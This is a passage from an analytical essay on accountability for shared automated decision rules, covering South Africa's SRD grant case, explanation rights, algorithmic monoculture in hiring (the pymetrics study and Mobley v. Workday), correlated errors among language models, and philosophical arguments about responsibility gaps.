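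A court that finds a shared rule unlawful may still have to work out what each person lost, or whether a particular applicant would have qualified anyway. Class actions also tend to end in settlements, which may pay compensation without explaining what went wrong or changing the rule. Many people never claim their share. The number who registered for the second Robodebt settlement was only about a quarter of the number who had received false debts. People also have to wait for compensation, and the rule can stay in use in the meantime unless the court orders it stopped.

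### South Africa's relief grant

A court can instead strike down the rule. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults with very little income. According to the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), people had to apply online. Software then looked for them in government records of tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and checked with their banks how much money they had received that month. If the total exceeded R624, the software refused the grant.

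Any deposit could count, and Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) gives the examples of a temporary loan and money received on behalf of someone else. If the bank check contradicted government records, the bank check prevailed.

People could appeal online but could not submit new evidence. A woman whose brother had sent her money for their mother's medicine could not explain the deposit, so the appeal repeated the original check with the same information. The organisations challenging the grant rules put the rejection rate for appeals at 99 per cent (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). At that rate, the 100 appeals in the agency example would help one person instead of 90. A high rejection rate could mean that the refusals were correct, but appeals that exclude new evidence cannot show whether they were.

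The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants sued in the public interest, so they did not have to assemble a class of refused applicants. Judge Leonard Twala ruled largely in their favour in January 2025. Both sides accepted that the government's records were unreliable, and he thought it absurd to expect poor applicants to keep the state's databases up to date. He found the bank check unfair and unreasonable because it ignored why people had received money. He also concluded that the government had used the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money.

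The judge did not need a precise error rate to find the method unlawful, which is another advantage of challenging the rule directly. The figures in the case did not establish one. Approved applications fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but the government required people to apply online and lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 at the same time, so the fall does not measure how many people the checks wrongly excluded. The applicants also relied on a 2021 report by the Southern Africa Labour and Development Research Unit, which suggested that the system wrongly rejected 35 per cent of eligible people. The researchers based that estimate on the age of the unemployment records and how often people change jobs, not on a sample of refused applications.

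Twala ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and the income limit over time. He also ruled that it could not count gifts and one-off payments as income. Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) adds that people must be able to present new evidence when they appeal. These orders would change the procedure for everyone, including people who had never heard of the case.

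The government appealed, which normally suspends such orders in South Africa. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, which Damons (2026) describes in *South Africa*, the government's lawyer said that about 15 million people were on the system and that requiring human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". He accepted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have their information corrected. The Treasury warned that the relief sought could cost up to R139 billion a year.

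Reviewing even 100,000 files takes a long time, so the warning about paralysis deserves to be taken seriously. But the government could let people explain a deposit when they appeal without making officials read every application. The R139 billion is the Treasury's highest estimate for a larger grant and a higher income limit, so it is a poor guide to the cost of correcting the checks. The lawyer's confidence in appeals is harder to accept, because the government had itself conceded in the High Court that the appeals were too narrow.

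*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not given judgment on 25 November 2026. About 8 million people were receiving the SRD grant. The government has extended it until March 2028, but the Treasury insisted that work on a permanent replacement wait for the ruling. A challenge to the whole rule can help many more people than an individual appeal, but it also gives the government more reason to contest it. In this case, the disputed rules were still in force 22 months after the first judgment.

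### What a right to an explanation adds

People can challenge a rule more easily if they know how it treated them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had given a poor result. The EU's highest court held in February 2025 that the GDPR entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually used to reach that result. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the outcome might be.

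The company could not refuse to provide an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. It had to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests and decide how much the customer could see. After the SCHUFA judgment, a company that only produces a score may also have to provide such an explanation.

An explanation helps most when the data is wrong. A customer who learns that two more years at the same address would have changed the result can check whether the company has the right address. The explanation does not show whether length of residence predicts unpaid phone bills or mainly excludes recent immigrants. To find that out, somebody has to collect and compare explanations from many customers. A consumer organisation or a class action lawyer could do so, but the judgment gives each person a right only to an explanation of their own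 case.

Australia will introduce a weaker duty on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by its privacy law will have to state in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs that make, or substantially help to make, decisions that significantly affect people. As Carney notes, they will not have to disclose how the programs work. A refused applicant may therefore learn that a computer was involved without learning what to complain about.

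### Can people claim compensation for a defective rule?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not careless. But it covers only death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. According to its introductory text, purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough by themselves to make a manufacturer liable under the directive.

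Someone who loses a benefit or is refused a loan because of faulty software therefore cannot use the directive to recover the money. A person who develops a medically recognised psychological illness after being wrongly told they owe a debt might be able to claim, because the illness counts as injury, and the claim could include earnings lost because of it. They would still have to show that the software was defective and caused the illness, although the directive lets courts presume some of these facts in difficult cases and order companies to disclose evidence.

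The directive also applies mainly to manufacturers and suppliers. An agency that buys sound software and sets an unlawful income limit would probably not be liable under it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue when someone was at fault for harm from AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. People who have lost only money must rely on national law, or on the GDPR if the organisation broke the GDPR's rules on personal data.

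## What changes when many organisations share one rule or one AI model?

All of Robodebt's false debts came from one government, so a royal commission could question the people who ran the scheme about all of them. Suppose instead that a woman applies to ten employers that use the same vendor's software to choose which applications recruiters read. The software gives her a low score, and all ten reject her. Each employer can explain its own rejection, and may have had good reasons for buying the software. But none of them decided that all ten should reject her, and none knows that the other nine did. The vendor has no contract with her, only with the employers.

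Researchers call the use of the same or closely similar decision rules by many organisations *algorithmic monoculture*. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field grows the same crop. Correlated errors make a single agency's total number of errors hard to predict. When organisations share a rule, their errors about the same person are also correlated, so someone misjudged by one is more likely to be misjudged by the others. Ten employers with ten different bad rules might make just as many mistakes, but they would spread them among more people.

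### When does an arbitrary rejection wrong someone?

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman asked in 2022 whether a rejected applicant can complain that a rule was arbitrary. Suppose a bank's model rejects graduates of a small college because the few in its training data all happened to default. The bank loses good customers as a result. But a graduate who objects on that ground is complaining that the bank pursues its profits inefficiently, and Creel and Hellman argue that the bank doesn't owe her efficiency. It would wrong her if it rejected her because of her race, or perhaps if it had announced different criteria and she had relied on them. Otherwise she has been unlucky, and she can apply to another bank.

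An applicant rejected by one bank can't turn to another for a different decision if both use the same model. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of a large share of jobs or loans needs a justification, because work and credit affect so much else in a person's life. An arbitrary rule has no justification, and even a rule that predicts repayment well may not justify nearly complete exclusion. The applicant's complaint is therefore stronger when more organisations use the rule and when the opportunity matters more. Breaking up a dominant vendor may not help, because competitors that train on the same data can learn the same false pattern.

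If Creel and Hellman are right, the woman with ten rejections may have a serious complaint about the ten together but none about any one of them, so she has no single employer to complain to.

### How a more accurate test can produce worse hires

Sharing a rule can also leave employers with worse hires. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) summarises a 2021 model by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in which two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own test or a more accurate shared one. Under plausible assumptions, there is always some shared test that each firm prefers whatever the other does, even though the two people hired would be better on average if both firms used their own tests.

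For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own test ranks the best candidate first 57.1 per cent of the time, and a shared test does so 59.8 per cent of the time. If the errors follow a standard model of random rankings (the Mallows model), each firm gets a better hire on average by choosing the shared test. But when both choose it, neither firm hires the best candidate 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent when both use their own tests. The two hires together are then worth 2.47 on average instead of 2.48.

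The difference arises because both firms pass over the best candidate if the shared test ranks her last. With separate tests, the second firm assesses her independently. The loss is tiny, but it is hard to hold anyone to account for it because each firm chose the more accurate test and would get worse hires by going back to its own.

### Four million applications to one vendor

The best evidence about real applicants comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, including Creel, 2026). Pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for large employers, gave the researchers records of 4,197,168 applications. About 3.4 million people had submitted them for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

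Applicants played 12 or 16 short computer games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 of the client's current employees played from how random people in the pymetrics database played. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Most employers therefore had their own models, but all the models relied largely on the same games. Applicants could play only once every 330 days, so the employers they applied to in that period used the same results.

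On average, the models did not recommend 41.8 per cent of the applications for a position. If ten employers each rejected that share independently, about one person in 6,000 would be rejected by all ten. In the pymetrics data, 4 per cent of the people who applied to ten positions, or one in 25, failed at all ten. Of those who applied to four, 10 per cent failed at all four, compared with about 3 per cent if the rejections had been independent.

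That calculation is rough, because people who apply many times may choose positions that reject more applicants. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the actual rates for the positions people had applied to. If the positions recommend shares s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₖ of their applicants, then the expected rate of failure at all k positions is

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₖ)

This is how often all the employers would reject if each assessed a different, randomly chosen person. The actual rate was higher for every number of applications the researchers examined.

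The excess does not by itself show that sharing a vendor caused the repeated rejections. Ten careful recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same weak candidate, and the researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. They compare their result with an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections there occurred about as often as would be expected if the companies' decisions were independent. But Kline and colleagues designed the résumés to be equally attractive apart from the traits they were testing, such as race and age. Real applicants differ far more, so at least some of the excess at pymetrics probably reflects differences in ability or suitability.

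The evidence is clearer where employers shared a single model. The researchers found 42 models that were each used for positions at more than one employer. The few applicants who applied to two employers through the same model, with the same game results, got the same score twice, although they would reasonably have thought they had two separate chances.

Pymetrics could also run its models on people who had never applied for the jobs, because the same game results always produced the same score. It tested 939 randomly chosen applicants against 495 models, and every one of them would have passed at least 52, although passing would only have put their application in front of a recruiter. The researchers then considered only the positions that each person might plausibly have applied to, based on where similar applicants had applied. People would have had to apply to 25 of these to reduce the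 chance of failing everywhere to below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the models had been independent. So the models did not bar anyone from every job, but an applicant who had failed several times would have needed to keep trying for much longer than she might expect.

### Disparities that pooled figures hide

American regulators use a rule of thumb to spot possible discrimination in hiring. A group faces *adverse impact* if its selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the pymetrics models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached a similar conclusion from pooled figures.

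However, regulators designed the test for one job at one employer, and pooling results across jobs can hide large differences between groups. Suppose the model for one position recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, while the model for another recommends 40 of 100 white applicants and 70 of 100 Black applicants. The pooled rate is 50 per cent for both groups, even though each model recommends the two groups at very different rates.

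When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in about 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6 per cent). These positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3 per cent of positions and 14.7 per cent of applications. If the models for these positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

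The household error in Medicaid became obvious only when someone looked beyond the individual file. Here the vendor's overall figures looked acceptable, and the problem showed up only when they were broken down. An employer that relied on the overall figures would have had no reason to check its own positions. New York City's guidance on auditing hiring software appears to allow the same mistake, since its worked example seems to merge data from several employers.

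The study has other limits. Only 40 per cent of applicants stated their race. The data end in 2022, before employers widely used language models to read applications, and software that reads résumés may behave differently from software that scores games. The researchers did not know whom the employers hired, so they treated "do not recommend" as a rejection because positions received an average of 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read. That seems reasonable, but some employers may have considered people the models did not recommend. Adverse impact is only a reason to investigate, because an employer can sometimes justify it by showing that the test serves a real business need.

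### Does sharing a rule leave more people without jobs?

The philosopher Hedden and Raghavan, a co-author of the 2021 paper on shared tests, argue that critics have exaggerated the danger of exclusion. They start from the fact that employers have a roughly fixed number of vacancies. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90.

A candidate rejected by one employer may still be hired by another, even if all employers rank everyone in the same way. Once the first employer hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up. If two firms each hire one of three candidates and the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether the firms share one ranking or use two separate ones. With separate rankings, a candidate can come second on both lists and still be left out if the firms have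 different favourites.

A shared rule can still change who is left out, and critics fear that it will consistently exclude one group. Hedden and Raghavan think whether it does depends on the algorithms available. If every algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, a shared one will certainly exclude a whole group, while separate ones may not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but separate ones still could through an unlucky combination of rankings.

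They add that a shared rule may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because one ranking determines the results. With separate rules, the results also depend on which employers hire first and how their rankings interact. The pymetrics study partly supports this, since outsiders could check positions at 156 employers using one vendor's database. But pymetrics agreed to share the database, and the researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

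Hedden and Raghavan's argument about numbers depends on the vacancies being fixed. This is roughly true of jobs and university places, and they extend it to lending. It is not true of entitlements, such as benefits or insurance payments, because refusing one eligible person does not provide the money for another. If several insurers had copied Cigna's list of approved treatments, an error in the list would have left more patients without payment.

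Even when the number of vacancies is fixed, people may suffer more if the same applicants are rejected every time. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings would change. Algorithms should do this, but the pymetrics models scored only how applicants played its games. A new qualification could not improve an applicant's score, and she had to wait up to 330 days to play again.

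Hedden and Raghavan were responding to Creel's earlier work, not to the pymetrics data, and the two papers disagree less than you would expect from their titles.

| Claim | Bommasani and colleagues | Hedden and Raghavan |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor's models reject the same people more often than independent decisions would | Found this in the data | Accept that a shared screen would reject the same applications everywhere |
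| Failing the screen everywhere is a harm | Yes, because employers will probably reject these people | Only slightly, unless it changes who gets a job |
| More people end up without jobs | Did not measure this | No, if the number of vacancies is fixed |
| A shared rule is more likely to exclude a racial group | Found disparities, but had no comparable figures for separate vendors | Depends on the algorithms |
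| A shared rule makes discrimination easier to find | Found it with the vendor's co-operation | Probably |

The main dispute is whether it matters if no human ever reads a person's application. It probably matters little for someone who would not have been hired anyway. But an applicant whom the software has misjudged needs a recruiter to notice the mistake, and when employers share the same screening software, it can keep her application from all of their recruiters.

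Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that a shared rule may stop society from learning about people it has underestimated. In their simulations, separate algorithms identified the best candidates more reliably than a single algorithm of the same quality, because they selected different people to try. A shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did at least as well, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could build one in practice, since it would need every hiring manager's judgements.

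### Can applicants hold the vendor liable?

*Mobley v. Workday* is an ongoing lawsuit over whether the vendor is liable to the people its software screens. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

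As Montgomery (2026) notes in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, an employer answers for a discriminatory result whether it built the screening tool or bought it. Mobley wants the vendor, Workday, to be liable as well. American employment law also covers an employer's agents, and in 2024 the court accepted that Workday could be one. According to the law firm Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court found it plausible that employers had handed over their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. The ruling relied heavily on how much the software decided by itself. A vendor therefore has a legal reason to insist, as Workday does, that its customers make the decisions.

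In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* describes four other plaintiffs who say they submitted hundreds of applications to employers using Workday and were rejected almost every time, without an interview. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that Mobley had met the low standard for this stage by alleging that the use of Workday's recommendation system was a unified policy. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

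The case expanded on 22 June 2026, when the court allowed claims under California civil rights law and the federal disability law, including the allegation that the software used gaps in work history as a proxy for disability. Workday had also argued that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot sue under the federal age law over a practice that merely has a discriminatory effect. The court ruled that they can, and in July it refused to let Workday appeal that ruling early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

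The dispute is now about whether the applicants can sue together. On 10 November, Workday asked the court to reject proposed classes that could include millions of applicants and to break up the group of 15,000, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. On this view, a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday had acted as an employer's agent.

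In effect, Workday argues that its customers do not share a rule. If the court agrees, the applicants will be in much the same position as the women at Walmart, who could not find one decision behind their many rejections. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' statements mention 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups. This comparison proves little, because most job applications end that way anyway. A useful comparison would need the rates for older and younger applicants, but the data the plaintiffs have obtained do not include age.

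Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday acted as the employers' agent. The law the plaintiffs are using protects people only from discrimination on grounds such as race, age and disability. Even if they win, it would not help the woman with ten rejections if the software had underrated her for some other reason, however many employers used it.

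### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Employers that buy from different vendors can still share a rule if the vendors built their products on the same language model. Even different models may make many of the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models in 2025. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had four options, so two models picking wrong answers at random would have agreed a third of the time. Errors tended to be more similar between models from the same company, and also between larger, more accurate models from different companies. If that pattern continues, newer models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will be the same across models.

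Shared training data is one likely reason that different organisations' models reject the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. Suppose one in 1,000 qualified people belongs to an unusual group, and several companies train their models on the same 1,000 examples. There is a 37 per cent chance that the data include nobody from that group. If so, all the models may reject its members, because the data contain no evidence that these people are qualified. With 5,000 examples, the chance that the group is missing falls below 1 per cent.

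Training a second model on the same data will not fix this kind of error, though it can help with errors caused by randomness in training, because another run may turn out differently. The result concerns simple yes-or-no classifiers rather than language models, which are trained on much more data. But an unusual career or disability may still be rare in that data, and rarer still in the examples used to train a model to recognise a good applicant.

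Language models also tend to make the same choices when nobody has made an error. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents each chose among 20 hauliers every day for 30 days. The agents ran on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the first day, models from all three developers most often chose the same haulier, which received up to 76 per cent of the requests but could not carry all the loads. Splitting the agents among the three models had no clearly detectable effect on market concentration. Showing the agents each haulier's remaining capacity reduced concentration by a third.

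In the market that the researchers illustrate, one haulier combined a low price with high reliability, so it was a sensible choice for any single customer. As in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the problem arose because everyone chose it. The simulation used invented companies, so it does not show how agents would sort job applicants. But it gives a reason to doubt that an employer can escape monoculture by choosing a different AI company, and suggests that the information the agents receive may matter more.

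### Who answers for a general-purpose model?

When an employer screens applicants with a product built on a general-purpose model, the developer, the vendor and the employer each control part of the rule. The developer can change the model but usually does not choose the score below which an employer rejects people. The vendor writes the instructions that tell the model what to look for. The employer can change the score or stop using the product, but cannot change the model. Each can truthfully say that somebody else controlled part of the decision, so none of them is a *rule owner* in the full sense. When the developer replaces the model, outcomes may change at many employers even though none of them decided to change anything.

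The EU's AI Act divides duties along similar lines. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it and give companies that build on it enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. A company that turns the model into a system for screening job applicants takes on the duties of that system's maker, such as managing its risks and testing it. The employer, as the *deployer*, must follow the maker's instructions and oversee the system. The duties for hiring systems have been postponed until December 2027. Montgomery reports that the European Parliament backed the postponement in June 2026.

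Contracts can shift more responsibility to the deployer. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and credit without human review. Human review may prevent some mistakes, but a reviewer at one employer still cannot see whether other employers have rejected the same person.

None of these duties expressly requires anyone to count such repeated rejections. Pymetrics could have counted them because it gave each applicant one identity number across all employers, and the researchers later used those numbers to do so. Counting would be harder for the developer of a language model. The developer may process applications for hundreds of products, but it usually has no common identifier for each applicant, and its contracts often limit what it may do with customers' data. A shared model can therefore affect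 more people than a shared vendor does, but its developer is less able to see the effect on any of them.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants them to behave. It lists correlation among the ways Claude differs from a human professional. All copies of a given model have the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes add up. The constitution also recommends that Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a particular message, then choose the response that would be best as a general policy.

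Treating an answer as a policy is a sensible way to think about replication, and few rule books for human officials require it. But the constitution guides the model's conduct and gives a rejected applicant no way to demand an explanation from Anthropic. The exercise also covers many people who each encounter the model once, but a job seeker may encounter it at ten employers, and the copy that reads her tenth application will normally have no information about the other nine.

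## Who is to blame for the total, and whom do people blame?

The woman whom ten employers rejected may want not only an explanation but also to know whether anyone deserves blame. That is a separate question from who must account for what happened. Some philosophers think that when certain automated systems do harm, nobody is to blame, because nobody had enough control or knowledge. They call this a *responsibility gap*. This claim is narrower than the claim that there is an accountability gap, since it concerns only moral blame.

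### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, that it could happen.
2. When some automated systems cause harm, nobody had enough control or knowledge.
3. Nobody is therefore to blame for those harms.

Philosophers broadly accept the conditions in the first premise but disagree about what they require (Goetze 2022, *Mind the Gap*). Michael Zimmerman thinks ignorance excuses people unless it results from something they did earlier while knowing it was wrong. George Sher thinks people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from their own beliefs and dispositions, even if they never realised they were doing wrong. An official who approved a rule without wondering how often it would fail might escape blame on Zimmerman's account, but probably not on Sher's.

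The second premise comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). The operator of an ordinary machine knows from the manual what it will do, and so controls it and accepts responsibility for using it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias argues that this division of responsibility fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In one of his examples, a lift system adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the system would learn from that building. Such a system also has to try things that may not work, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up these machines and must find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

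In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because he believes somebody must be able to answer for every death in war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not have predicted the attack, its commander did not control it, and punishing the aircraft would make no sense because it cannot suffer.

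### Fixed rules and learning systems

Many of the rules that have harmed people in large numbers fall outside this argument. Matthias himself writes that with a conventional program people can always find and fix the errors, and that the programmer can "rightly be held responsible for any misbehaviour of the machine". Robodebt's averaging formula was a conventional program. (Blaming its programmers would still be unfair, since they wrote what officials had asked for.)

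A model that an agency trains once and leaves unchanged is a harder case. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned, but Matthias accepts that people can test it. The agency can therefore estimate the error rate before it applies the model to anyone. His argument is more convincing for a system that keeps learning from live cases, because its rule may have changed since the last test.

Goetze thinks similar gaps arise with many computer systems that use no AI, partly because large teams and long chains of decisions reduce each person's control. However, this is mostly the problem of many hands, which makes it hard to identify who is at fault but doesn't show that no one is.

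Even with a learning system, an agency may know too little to be blamed for a particular wrong refusal but enough to be blamed for the total. Matthias argues in a footnote that statistical predictions don't help to assign responsibility, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a given lift will. That is a reasonable defence for the manufacturer of the executive's lift, but not for an agency whose rule wrongly refuses 5 per cent of claimants. Even if the agency had only 100 claimants and the errors were independent, the chance of no wrong refusals would be about 0.6 per cent. With 100,000 claimants, it can be practically certain that it will wrongly refuse a large number of people, although it cannot say which ones.

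### Blame for adopting a rule

Two versions of the agency's story show how widely the main replies to the argument apply. In the *known-error case*, tests before the launch show that the rule will wrongly refuse about 5 per cent of claimants, and the director approves it. In the *bank-fault case*, careful tests find almost no errors. Then an unprecedented kind of fault makes a bank report some deposits twice, and the agency wrongly refuses 5,000 people over a weekend.

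One reply is that whoever adopts a rule is responsible for the errors they could foresee, including how those errors are distributed among people. A parliament that raises the speed limit, for example, cannot know who will die as a result, but it can estimate how many more people will die and has to justify that number. Sparrow accepts something similar for simpler weapons. If the manufacturer has warned that a weapon may hit the wrong target, the people who deploy it take on the responsibility, as they do when they fire long-range artillery. He thinks this stops being fair once weapons truly choose their own targets, but a benefit rule with a measured error rate is much more like artillery.

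In the known-error case, the director must therefore justify the 5,000 wrongful refusals, but she is not necessarily to blame for them. If caseworkers would have wrongly refused 8,000 people, the rule has reduced wrongful refusals by 3,000, and the director deserves some credit, though she still owes the 5,000 a practical way to get their money. If a cheap extra check would have halved the errors, she is to blame for leaving it out. If the tests showed that 4,000 of the 5,000 would be people with irregular wages, she has to justify that as well as the total.

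Matthias describes a lung cancer detector whose designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. He concludes that the programmer did the best he could and is not responsible for the false alarms. That conclusion seems hasty. The choice may well have been right, but somebody deliberately preferred one kind of error to the other and can explain why.

The comparison with legislators is limited because they usually debate their choices in public and voters can remove them. The director has to make a similar choice but was not elected, so she shares their duty to justify the rule without having their authority to decide who should bear its errors.

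On this reply, nobody is to blame for the first weekend in the bank-fault case. *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) discusses whether responsibility can be traced back to an earlier choice. For example, we blame a drunk driver who could no longer control the car, because the driver chose to drink. But adopting a well-tested rule is not like choosing to get drunk, so the director would be to blame only if she had neglected something, such as setting up a way to notice a sudden jump in refusals.

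A fault in a shared rule quickly produces a lot of evidence, so the person in charge of the rule can plead ignorance for less time than a caseworker who makes the same mistake twice a year. If complaints arrive on Monday and she leaves the rule running, she can foresee Tuesday's refusals. Robodebt's officials could not plead ignorance once the tribunal began to rule against income averaging, and their own lawyers had warned them years earlier.

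### Too many responsible people

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that harm from AI usually leaves too many people responsible, not too few, as philosophers have supposed. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he had taken care.

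Under what Kiener calls *strict moral answerability*, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, whether or not they did anything wrong. Engineers, testers, managers and users of an AI system will often all meet this test. The involvement of others does not excuse any of them, because each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. A minor contributor may have a weaker obligation to answer, but is still answerable.

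This reply covers the bank-fault case better than the previous one. The bank's programmers, the agency's designers and testers, and the director can all owe the claimants an answer even if none of them was careless. They also owe an answer in the known-error case, and the director's answer may show that she was at fault. Kiener allows blame when an inquiry finds fault, but thinks we should not assume that blame is needed.

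He admits that abundance creates a dilemma, because making everybody answer is impractical and picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. Replication makes this worse. The lorry driver owes an answer to one family, but if 30 people contributed to the agency's rule and each owed an answer to all 5,000 claimants, they would owe 150,000 answers in total. Somebody has to answer on behalf of the others, and the choice is less arbitrary if the agency makes it before anything goes wrong.

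An explanation may also not be enough for the people harmed. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse from whom the Australian government took A$11,500, could read the Royal Commission's long explanation of Robodebt and was still disappointed that so little had happened to the people responsible. Anyone who thinks explanation is the main thing people owe to those they harm has to show why she was wrong to want more, at least where officials had been warned.

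### Blaming the organisation

If no individual had both knowledge and control, perhaps the organisation did. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use voting examples to argue that a group can reach decisions that differ from its members' decisions. Suppose the agency's board will approve a rule only if it is both lawful and accurate enough.

| Board member | Lawful? | Accurate enough? | Would approve the rule? |
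|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Yes | No | No |
| Beth | No | Yes | No |
| Carlos | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two questions separately, both pass by two votes to one and the board approves the rule. Yet Ahmed and Beth, a majority, think the agency should not use it. Each can truthfully say so afterwards, and it seems natural to blame the board as a whole. (One could also blame all three for agreeing to vote that way.)

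Philosophers disagree about whether organisations can be to blame. Mainz and colleagues quote Johannes Himmelreich, who classes groups with computer programs as agents that can act but cannot be responsible. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, are more willing to blame organisations. They point out that people do resent groups, sometimes with good reason, and that groups seem able to have reasons for what they do. They add that if a group's responsibility is only that of its members, then the members are responsible.

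Punishment is a problem on either view. Sparrow rules out punishing a machine because it cannot suffer, but a government agency cannot suffer either. Taxpayers would pay any fine, just as they paid for the refunds and settlements after Robodebt. Blaming an agency makes more sense as a demand that it give its reasons and change its behaviour.

In the known-error case, this reply is most useful if the knowledge was divided. The tester might have known the error rate but had no authority to stop the launch, while the director could have stopped it but never read the report. The agency had both the knowledge and the control, and is to blame for failing to bring them together. In the bank-fault case, the agency was as ignorant as its staff. It still owes the 5,000 people their benefits, but that is because they were entitled to them all along.

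Matthias now emphasises organisations. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, he argued that closing the responsibility gap means confronting large technology firms such as Apple and Google, along with wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This complaint is about power, and it would apply even if engineers could predict everything their systems did.

### Taking responsibility without fault

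Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame when an autonomous system causes harm, but argues that the people who built it should take responsibility anyway. He compares them to parents whose child pours hot gravy over a cousin. The parents did not do it, but we expect them to apologise, help clean up and check that the cousin is unhurt. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood what it means to be a parent.

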